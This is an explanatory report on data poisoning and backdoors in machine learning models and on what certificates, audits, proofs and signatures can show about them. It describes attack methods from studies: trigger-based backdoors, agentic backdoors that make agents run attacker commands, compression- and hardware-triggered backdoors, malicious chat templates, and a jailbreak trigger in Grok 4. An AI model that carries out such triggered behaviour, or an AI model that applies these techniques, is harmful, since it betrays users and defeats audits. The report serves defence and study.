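# Certifying machine learning models against data poisoning: what a certificate means, who offers audits, and when an uncertified model may be used

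## Data poisoning, backdoors and the meaning of certification

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, alters or removes training examples so that the finished machine learning model behaves as the attacker wants. In a related attack, model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) or with a pre-trained model that other people build on. Either attack can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a pattern or a circumstance. Without the trigger, the model passes ordinary tests.

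Anyone deciding whether to rely on a model would like a certificate that nobody has done this to it. Whether anyone can issue one depends on how the attacks work, how little they need, and which of four quite different things "certified" means.

### How a model learns, and where an attacker can get in

A model starts as a large set of weights with random values. The training program feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing text. This first stage, pretraining, draws mostly on text from the public web. In the second stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of example conversations. They often also train it on people's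 preferences between answers or reward it for correct solutions.

Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, contrasts machine learning models with ordinary software, in which explicit instructions determine what happens. No programmer writes down how a trained model will behave, and poisoned examples can compromise the model without leaving obvious traces in it.

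The public web is the most open route for poisoning because anybody can write on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in comment sections would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. When they simulated planting their own text there, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the quality filters of one open training pipeline. The combined rate is roughly 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The estimate uses only one set of filters and wasn't tested in a live attack, so the rate at a large company could be quite different. An attacker could also poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection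 of captioned images, for about $60, according to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

Fine-tuning data is smaller and mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or a compromised contractor. But Banerjee thinks such attacks may succeed more often, because an insider can study the company's filters and write examples that get past them.

Many organisations never pretrain a model and instead start from weights that someone else has published, so they inherit whatever those weights contain.

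The last point of attack is the serving system, the software that runs the finished model for its users. An attacker with access to it can replace the legitimate weights with poisoned ones, which, as Banerjee notes, bypasses every protection of the training data. Attackers can also plant malicious documents among those a system looks up while answering. The same survey cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five such documents per targeted question. A system's standing instructions can also cause harmful output. In July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, traced offensive replies from its @grok account to particular lines in those instructions, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. This was neither data poisoning nor model poisoning, though a user would have had trouble telling the difference.

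### What poisoning does to a model

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text of small language models and measured the damage on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

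Δ(ε) = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

The simplest theory predicts that the exponent *a* is 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the error grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. In the trained models, however, the exponent was not an integer, and it drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal. A buyer mainly needs to know that this damage grows with the poisoned share and shows up in ordinary measurements of quality.

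Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour only on chosen inputs. Graf and colleagues added short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data, then tested which of the two the model preferred on questions it had not seen. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. This bias appears without a secret trigger word, but an evaluator will find it only by asking about the right topic, such as aircraft makers.

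A backdoor can be hard to detect with ordinary tests. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, built a very small one in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all 7, and mixed them with thousands of correctly labelled images that had no patch. The trained network then read 60.5% of patched test images as 7, even though these showed digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) that had never carried a patch in training. Without the patch it almost never made that mistake, so a test set of ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor.

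### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers mostly described an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data. By that measure large models seemed hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the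 usual amount of text, and ran all 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the team had the model continue each of 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

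One hundred poisoned documents did not work. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The result was almost the same for both models, although the larger one trained on twenty times as much clean data.

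Souly and colleagues ran two further sets of experiments, with similar results. In the first, they resumed the training of an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. In the second, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

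The paper acknowledges several limits. Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they left more complex behaviour, such as hostile actions by an AI agent, to later work. In the German experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. In its own account of the study, Anthropic added that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models. It also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set at all, because anyone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

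### What later experiments changed

Work published in 2026 has filled some of these gaps, and the answers do not line up neatly.

The most worrying result is that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive clean post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the hostile command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so the attack got stronger with size. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models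 averaged 58.5% after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one, so these scores would not have revealed the poisoning.

These numbers need some care, though. The team poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, more than 200 times the volume of text in the 250 documents. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. And when they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study, for a far weaker effect. (Hu and colleagues also cite that study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, which Souly and colleagues expressly say they did not assess.)

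Other teams found that clean post-training does help. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean conversations left about 40% of the planted brand preference in the smallest model but under 15% in the two largest, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a fine-tuning backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time until clean preference training disabled it. One plausible reason for the disagreement is that a brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so later training can correct it, whereas a backdoor produces no behaviour to correct if its trigger never appears in that training. This would not explain the preference-training result, and no experiment has yet compared the cases directly. Developers therefore do not yet have good evidence for claiming that post-training would have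 removed any poison.

The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data has held up better, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, meant to plant a backdoor in how an agent calls its software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The attacker's choice of examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different selections of the same number of examples from the same pool gave success rates from 3% to 80%. A low success rate in a test of one random selection may therefore be a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do.

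Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In the digit experiment of Clarke and colleagues, the 500 patched images fooled the network only 9.8% of the time before the team added 9,000 clean images of the same digits, and more often afterwards. The effect was starker in a language model. The team collected 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written for a user called Michael while instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. After the team mixed in 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. They suggest that because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, the model cannot learn from those lists which of the two goes with the German. Clean examples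 of the same task without the name remove that ambiguity. An auditor who examined only the 5,000 lists, or even trained a test model on them, would not have found the backdoor.

The figure of 250 was measured for one simple behaviour, before post-training, in models much smaller than today's leading models. In other settings, fewer may be enough for an attack, or 250 may be too few.

### Grok 4 and the "!Pliny" prompt

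Researchers planted all of these backdoors on purpose, but Banerjee reports one that seems to have arisen by accident in a commercial product. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had for years published jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on GitHub and X. xAI trained Grok 4 on data from X. According to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

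If that is right, it is the best example of public text creating a working backdoor in a deployed model. The evidence is thin, since Banerjee gives the case one paragraph and reports no experiment or success rate. Web search could also explain the behaviour, because Grok 4 could search while answering. In July 2025 xAI explained that the model, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A prompt containing "!Pliny" could similarly have led the model to look up Pliny's jailbreaks, in which case the hostile text was in the search results and the weights were not poisoned. Axios (2025) described X as supplying Grok with both human-written text and live information, which is consistent with either explanation. Running the model with search switched off would have helped greatly in telling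 them apart.

The case is not proof of real-world poisoning, and other claims are no firmer. Banerjee examined the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites with millions of articles apparently written for AI crawlers, and found no good evidence that their content had entered training sets and changed how models behave.

### Four things called certification

A seller who describes a model as "certified" against tampering could mean any of four things, and they offer very different assurance.

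In the strict sense, certification means that an independent body checks something against published requirements and issues a certificate of conformity stating that it meets them. The first thing to look for on a certificate is what it covers. Many cover how an organisation manages its work, so a company can hold a genuine certificate even if no outsider has examined the model it sells.

An auditor's report is different from a certificate. The auditor examines the model, the data or the company against agreed criteria and reports the findings, including the bad ones. The audit doesn't have to lead to a certificate. A frank report with three serious findings may well be more useful to a buyer than a certificate with none, provided the buyer can read it. A buyer who sees only "independently audited" in a brochure learns that an audit took place, but not what it found.

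A developer can also declare on its own authority that its product meets a requirement. European law accepts this for many ordinary products, letting the manufacturer apply the CE mark based on its own declaration and holding it responsible if the declaration is false. Poisoning adds a difficulty because the developer may be the victim. It can declare in good faith that its model is clean and be wrong because it didn't detect the attack.

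The fourth meaning comes from mathematics. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), which *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) cites, has "certified" in its title, but no certification body was involved. In the research literature, a robustness certificate is a proof that a prediction would not change under any poisoning up to a stated size. Its authority comes from the proof, which anyone with the relevant training can check, and it holds only under the proof's assumptions. For example, a proof about poisoned training examples gives no protection against somebody who replaces the weights file afterwards.

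Only the first of the four has an established system for assessing whoever does the checking. Accreditation bodies assess certification bodies by inspecting their procedures, testing their independence and the competence of their staff, and watching their auditors at work, and they repeat the assessment periodically. Each European Union member state must appoint a single national accreditation body, which in Germany is DAkkS. The British government recognises UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The United States has several accreditation bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board, rather than a single national one. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and accept each other's results under international agreements, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another.

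Accreditation is often voluntary, and in many places a firm can issue certificates without it. Accreditation covers only a named scope of work. A firm accredited to certify how companies manage information security has shown that it can do that job, but not that it could find a backdoor in a neural network. Accreditation bodies generally publish these scopes, so a buyer can look one up before relying on a certificate.

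## What a certificate against poisoning would have to state

Even a competent, accredited issuer needs a precise claim to certify, and "free of poisoning" is too vague to check. *Machine Learning Certification*, an explainer from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, offers a better starting point: the submitted model has (a) a given property, up to (b) a given threshold, over (c) a given range of inputs. The parties specify all three before somebody verifies the claim.

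The explainer illustrates this with a toy model, y = x². The model is stable around an input if moving that input by less than a threshold also moves the output by less than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the model is unstable around an input of 1, because raising the input to 1.29 raises the output by 0.66, to about 1.66. It is stable around an input of 0.1, because no input between −0.2 and 0.4 moves the output by more than 0.15. A certificate of stability to 0.3 therefore means very little unless it also states the range of inputs it covers.

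A certificate against poisoning has to express its threshold as a number of poisoned examples and state what else the attacker could change. It also has to identify the exact model submitted, because someone may replace it. A meaningful certificate has seven parts: the exact object, the threat model, the property, its numerical limit, the evidence, the issuer and the expiry date.

European law already requires some of these details. When an approved assessment body certifies a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the certificate must give the provider's name and address, the body's conclusions, any conditions for validity and the data needed to identify the system, according to the European Commission's *Annex 7*. The list doesn't include a threat model or a numerical limit, though an issuer could add both.

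### Five claims that sound alike

A buyer may well be offered something shorter than a seven-part certificate. Five short claims are easy to confuse.

A developer whose data came from known sources can trace a suspicious example and work out which models a compromised source has affected, but that doesn't show the examples are clean. Members of the public can post on X, which was a known source of Grok 4's training data, and in the comment sections of many well-known websites. A hospital archive is a known source even if somebody bribed one of the people who label its images.

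The claim "Our training withstands up to *k* poisoned examples" is the strongest of the five because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker who stays within *k* cannot change any prediction that the proof covers. But the proof doesn't cover *k* + 1 examples, so a *k* of 40 would not have protected against the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Namiot and Sneps-Sneppe also point out, in *On Audit and Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, that a robust system can keep giving the same incorrect answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a security risk in what users expect from "guaranteed" robustness. Both papers mainly discuss inputs that an attacker alters while the model is in use, but the same misunderstandings can arise with poisoning.

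The value of the statement "We found no backdoor" depends on how often the test detects a backdoor when there is one. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 20% of those and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.8%. If the scanner catches 95%, the chance falls to 0.05%. A detection rate of 20% is plausible, since Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, measured that combined rate for five well-known methods on uncompressed image classifiers.

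A certificate could state that the developer follows security procedures, which give outsiders fewer opportunities to tamper with the data or the weights. But a developer can follow every procedure and still buy poisoned examples from a contractor, so this claim doesn't establish that any particular model is clean.

"This is the file we examined." The usual evidence is a digest, a short string computed from a file, which in practice changes if anyone alters the file at all. If the digests match, the buyer has the same file as the examiner and can rely on the examiner's findings as far as they go. A backdoored file has a valid digest too. Nor does the digest cover what happens after the file is loaded. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, demonstrated in a laboratory that a malicious software module could rewrite a model's weights in the graphics processor's memory and corrupt its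 answers. (Their company, Stealthium, sells a tool to detect this.)

A buyer always needs the model file's digest, because without it a proof or a clean scan may apply to a different file from the one the buyer runs.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate is for an invented product from an invented company. It relies on a kind of proof that lets the program work out, for each new X-ray, how many training images someone would have to change to alter the answer.

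| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Object | LungView 2.1, which sorts adult chest X-rays into "refer" and "do not refer". This certificate covers the weights file, program and configuration file whose digests appear in Annex A, running in 32-bit arithmetic on the processor model named there. |
| Threat model | The attacker knew the whole training method, could insert, remove or alter training images and their labels, and can add a mark to an X-ray that a hospital later submits. The attacker could not change the training program or the weights. |
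| Property | Whenever LungView displays "protected" beside an answer, training without the attacker's changes would have led to the same answer for the same X-ray. |
| Numerical limit | The property holds for up to 25 changed images in a training set of 118,400. LungView displayed "protected" for 82% of 10,000 test X-rays from the four hospitals in Annex B. The true share for those hospitals is between 80% and 84%, with 99.9% confidence. Other answers have no protection. |
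| Evidence | The issuer checked the proof in Annex C and repeated the training from the archived data. It selected the test X-rays at random after the developer had submitted the digests. The issuer did not scan for backdoors. |
| Issuer | Example Assurance Ltd, accredited to test medical image classifiers. The developer paid the fee. |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027, or immediately after any fine-tuning, compression, or change to the files, arithmetic or processor model. |

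Without the first row, the developer could show the certificate to buyers of version 2.2, or of a compressed copy for cheaper machines. A product name isn't enough, because the files behind a name can change. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker published models with Windows malware hidden at the end of the file. Later the attacker changed the chat template, the text the software wraps around each user's message, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the malware. A digest of the weights alone would not detect such a change, so the certificate also covers the program and the configuration.

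If the certificate didn't state a threat model, a hospital might assume that it covered a dishonest employee editing the weights. The sample certificate excludes that case, so the hospital would need other evidence that no employee had done this, such as the developer's access records.

If a certificate doesn't state which property it guarantees, "certified against 25 poisoned images" could mean only that 25 poisoned images would hardly reduce overall accuracy. An attacker might still be able to make the software miss one patient's cancer.

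The numerical limit is the easiest part to leave out and probably the most important. Without it, the certificate could rely on a proof that covers only one poisoned image. Even 25 images are only 0.02% of the training set, but a bribed labeller who handled 1% of it could alter 1,184. Whether 25 is enough depends on who might attack, and RBC Borealis notes that there is little guidance on choosing thresholds or explaining them to the people affected. Omitting the 82% would hide that nearly one answer in five has no protection. Those are likely to be the difficult X-rays, where the software's answer is least clear-cut, so the hospital would want a radiologist to read them without relying on it.

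A reader needs the evidence to tell a proof from a scan that found no poisoning. The repeated training matters because a proof about one training method doesn't apply if the developer used another. The issuer's name lets the reader check that the document isn't the developer's own declaration. Without the expiry row, the hospital could replace its computers in 2028 and keep displaying a certificate that no longer applied.

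### Why a certificate lapses

Fine-tuning changes the weights and adds training examples that the proof didn't count. Even harmless new data can be a problem, since *Homeopathic Learning* showed that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *All-in-One* (2026) reports something similar for a version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with dormant hidden behaviour, which the researchers fine-tuned on two harmless datasets. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fine-tuning activated the hidden behaviour within 100 steps. The attack then succeeded 93% of the time in one scenario and 71% in the other, and its success rate was still high after 1,500 steps. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises, the success rate never rose above 14% in the reported measurements and was zero by step 400. The researchers had not designed the attack around fine-tuning, and they don't yet know which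 data reliably activates the hidden behaviour. A buyer therefore can't assume that a certified model will stay safe after fine-tuning just because the new data is harmless.

Compression usually means quantization, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes backdoors that become active only after this rounding, so an auditor who tests the original full-precision file could pass it in good faith. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that testing the exact compressed file would have exposed the hidden behaviour in all of its experiments.

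Compression can also make an ordinary backdoor harder to find. When Pandey and Ye reduced their backdoored image classifiers to 8-bit precision, the combined detection rate of five methods fell from 20% to zero, while the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, one method detected the backdoor in a classifier of traffic signs but missed it in a classifier of everyday objects. An auditor should therefore examine both the original and compressed versions of a model and compare their behaviour.

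A model may become less safe even without an attacker. According to research cited in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and a model that scores well on ordinary tasks can still pose risks after compression.

A change of hardware leaves the file untouched, so it is the easiest of these changes to overlook. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration that the security company presented in November. Its researchers ran the same language model on an Apple Mac and on a server with an NVIDIA A100 processor, using weight files with matching digests. They then typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run commands on the computer. When the model ran on the Mac, the Calculator program opened. When it ran on the A100, Codex only returned a polite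 greeting. Opening Calculator is harmless, but an attacker could choose a harmful command instead. An auditor who tested this model only on the A100 would have missed the attack despite having the correct file.

CertiK built its model to do this, and the small numerical differences between processors are normally harmless. But Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, where they made image classifiers that gave different answers to a chosen picture on different NVIDIA processors. They succeeded in at least about 94% of attempts with almost every pair of devices they tried. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test would hardly have shown the change.

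Mathematical proofs have the same weakness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) studied verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of neural networks. These verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds its numbers and may add them in a different order. The researchers built networks whose behaviour depended on such details and misled every verifier they tested. The paper concludes that verification has to include the environment in which the network will run. The LungView certificate therefore names a processor and a number format.

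A certificate should have an end date even if nobody changes anything about the model, because patients and X-ray machines change. RBC Borealis says that models may need periodic recertification but that nobody knows how often. Under the AI Act, certificates can last up to five years for some high-risk systems and four for others, and the issuing body can suspend, restrict or withdraw one earlier, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. Four years seems far too long for poisoning, because most of the attacks described here date from the past twelve months.

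### Tying the certificate to the model in use

A hospital with its own copy of LungView can check the digest itself, but customers of a company that keeps its model secret and sells only the outputs cannot. Such a company could pass an audit with one model and then serve another.

A company can use cryptography to prove to an auditor that its model meets a requirement without showing the auditor the model. The company first publishes a commitment to the model, which hides the model's contents and prevents the company from later substituting a different one. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that the committed model meets the requirement and reveals nothing else about it. Once the model is in service, the company can attach to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it.

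*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that an audit needs this binding, but that binding alone is not enough. If a dishonest company sees the auditor's test data before this binding takes place, it can build a model to fit that data. In the paper's running example, an insurer that wants to deny claims trains a model on the auditor's cases with the correct answers, surrounded by near-copies labelled "deny". The model is almost perfect on the audit and denies nearly everything else. In experiments with decision trees, a simple kind of model, such attacks passed audits with over 99% accuracy while scoring below 30% on fresh cases from the same source. Common statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reliably detect these attacks. Of the nine published auditing schemes examined, six were at least partly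 vulnerable.

Their solution is to fix the order of events. The company commits to its model, the auditor then draws *n* fresh test cases at random, and only then does the company prove how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the requirement is a true error rate of at most *t*. The auditor allows a margin *δ* for chance and passes the model if its measured error is at most *t* + *δ*. Luck and colleagues prove that a model which passes has, with high probability, a true error rate of at most *t* + 2*δ*, even if the company cheats. The chance that a worse model slips through is at most

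2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than 2 percentage points is at most about 0.07%. If the requirement is 5% error, the auditor passes a model whose measured error is 7% or less and can be confident that its true error is no more than 9%. The guarantee covers only cases like those the auditor sampled. The auditor normally needs new test data for every audit because the company sees the old set.

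Luck and colleagues make clear that the protocol doesn't look for poisoned data. A backdoor that fires on one case in a million adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error rate, so a model containing it would pass easily. A certificate against poisoning could use the protocol's order of events, as LungView's certificate does for its test X-rays, but it would still need separate evidence about the poison.

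The other obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues ran a comparable audit for fairness on a small model of 100 shallow decision trees with 10,000 test cases. The proof took 42 seconds to generate and 2 seconds to check. For large AI models that customers use through the cloud, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the burden of existing proof systems prohibitive and are working on proofs that need less computation. For now, those customers generally have to trust the provider that the certified model is the one answering.

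## Checking where the training data and weights came from

Provenance, the record of where data and weights came from and who changed them, is a natural place for an auditor to start. Good records can show who could have poisoned a model and how much of the training set those people could reach, but they can't show that the model is clean.

Guidance on keeping such records is fairly new. ETSI, a European standards body, found no legal, policy or standards framework specifically for the security of AI data supply chains in its report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). Its newer standard EN 304 223 includes documentation requirements. Most of the methods below come from ordinary software security.

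### Keeping the record

The developer should begin by listing every data source, every base model, and every model that wrote training examples. Banerjee describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model instructed to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference transfers only when both models have the same base model. An entry such as "synthetic data, made in-house" is therefore incomplete without the name and version of the model that made the data.

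For each item it collects, the developer then records the web address, the time and a hash, also called a digest, which a cryptographic hash function calculates from the file. Under the widely used SHA-256 function, the digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Both are 64 characters long, as is the digest of a 100-gigabyte weights file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. A developer who stored an X-ray's digest in March can tell in November whether even one pixel has changed, but not whether the X-ray was genuine in March.

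It also matters who computes the hash and when. LAION-400M, the image collection that an attacker could partly poison for about $60, is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. If a domain lapses, whoever buys it can put a different picture at the old address. A developer who hashes the picture after downloading it would then be hashing the attacker's version. To detect the swap, the developer needs a hash of the original picture from the people who compiled the list.

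After collection, the developer limits who can change the data, keeps old versions, has a second person approve each change and logs both people's names. The digests are of little use if the same employee can edit both an image and the list of digests.

The log of a training run should contain the version of the training program, its settings, the random seed, the order of the examples and periodic snapshots of the weights. Developers already save snapshots routinely and measure the model's error at each one. Banerjee points out that crude tampering, such as adding random noise to the weights, would make that error jump suddenly. A careful backdoor might cause no jump. Banerjee also suspects that some developers are moving too fast even to compare the error from one snapshot to the next.

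When training ends, the developer signs the weights. A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a secret key. Suppose a developer using RSA, one common method, publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a file whose digest is 4, the developer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A buyer raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If somebody had altered the file so that its digest became 5, the check would fail, and without the 7 that person couldn't compute a signature that passes. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor.

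In the last step, whoever runs the model recomputes the digest of the deployed file and compares it with the signed digest, before loading the model and at regular intervals afterwards.

### Tools, and how many publishers use them

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for the signing and comparing steps. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to verify that a model is authentic and untampered. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the software hashes every file in the model, including metadata, and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest, so a separate configuration file or chat template gets the same protection as the weights.

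Publishers can sign models with their own long-lived keys, but anyone who steals a key can then sign any model in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. Each certificate names the person or automated process that requested it, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log helps a company notice when a rogue insider releases a model in its name.

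An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licence. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that these formats describe a model's history without any cryptographic check that the description is true, while Sigstore signs the files but doesn't cover where the training data came from. A bill of materials could therefore name a dataset the model wasn't trained on, by mistake or by fraud, and a valid signature on the weights wouldn't reveal the error.

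SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) comes from conventional software. Under SLSA, the system that builds a program signs a provenance record listing the repository, branch (line of development) and exact version of the code it used.

There seems to be no public count of how many models carry a signature or an SLSA record in 2026. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue NGC and Google's Kaggle have integrated model signing.

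The best evidence on bills of materials is indirect. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, using the information its publisher had posted. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, and a name gives far less information than an address, a time and a hash for each example. Just 211 bills contained a meaningful description of the model. The training information field was empty in every bill, though Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the software they used may affect which fields get filled.

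### The signed file is often not the file people run

Many users run a compressed version of a model, usually made by someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature doesn't match the compressed file, because compression may change every byte of the weights. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who published it, and an attacker could sign a backdoored file too.

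A third party has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same bytes to connect the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 that contained a suitable file recorded everything needed to rebuild it. By contrast, volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

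Most failures to rebuild a published file exactly come from incomplete records. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most, and the published information was enough to reproduce only one. The missing details were the precision chosen for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls how the computer rounds when it multiplies and adds. With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched on one common type of processor. For one small model, none of the 23 published compressed versions matched at first, but all of them did once it was known how they had been made.

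An approximate match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. In Liu and Tsai's tests, ordinary rounding differences could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical check missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match shows only that the compression was done without tampering. If the original weights contained a backdoor, or a weakness that compression activates, the rebuilt file would reproduce it.

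### Valid signatures on malicious packages

The Miasma attacks of June 2026 showed how an attacker can get genuine provenance records for malicious files. They hit ordinary software rather than models, but model publishers are now adopting the same kind of records.

On June 1, attackers published credential-stealing versions of Red Hat's JavaScript packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages in more than 90 malicious versions and confirmed that these versions carried authentic provenance signatures. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the malicious code to a compromised GitHub account.

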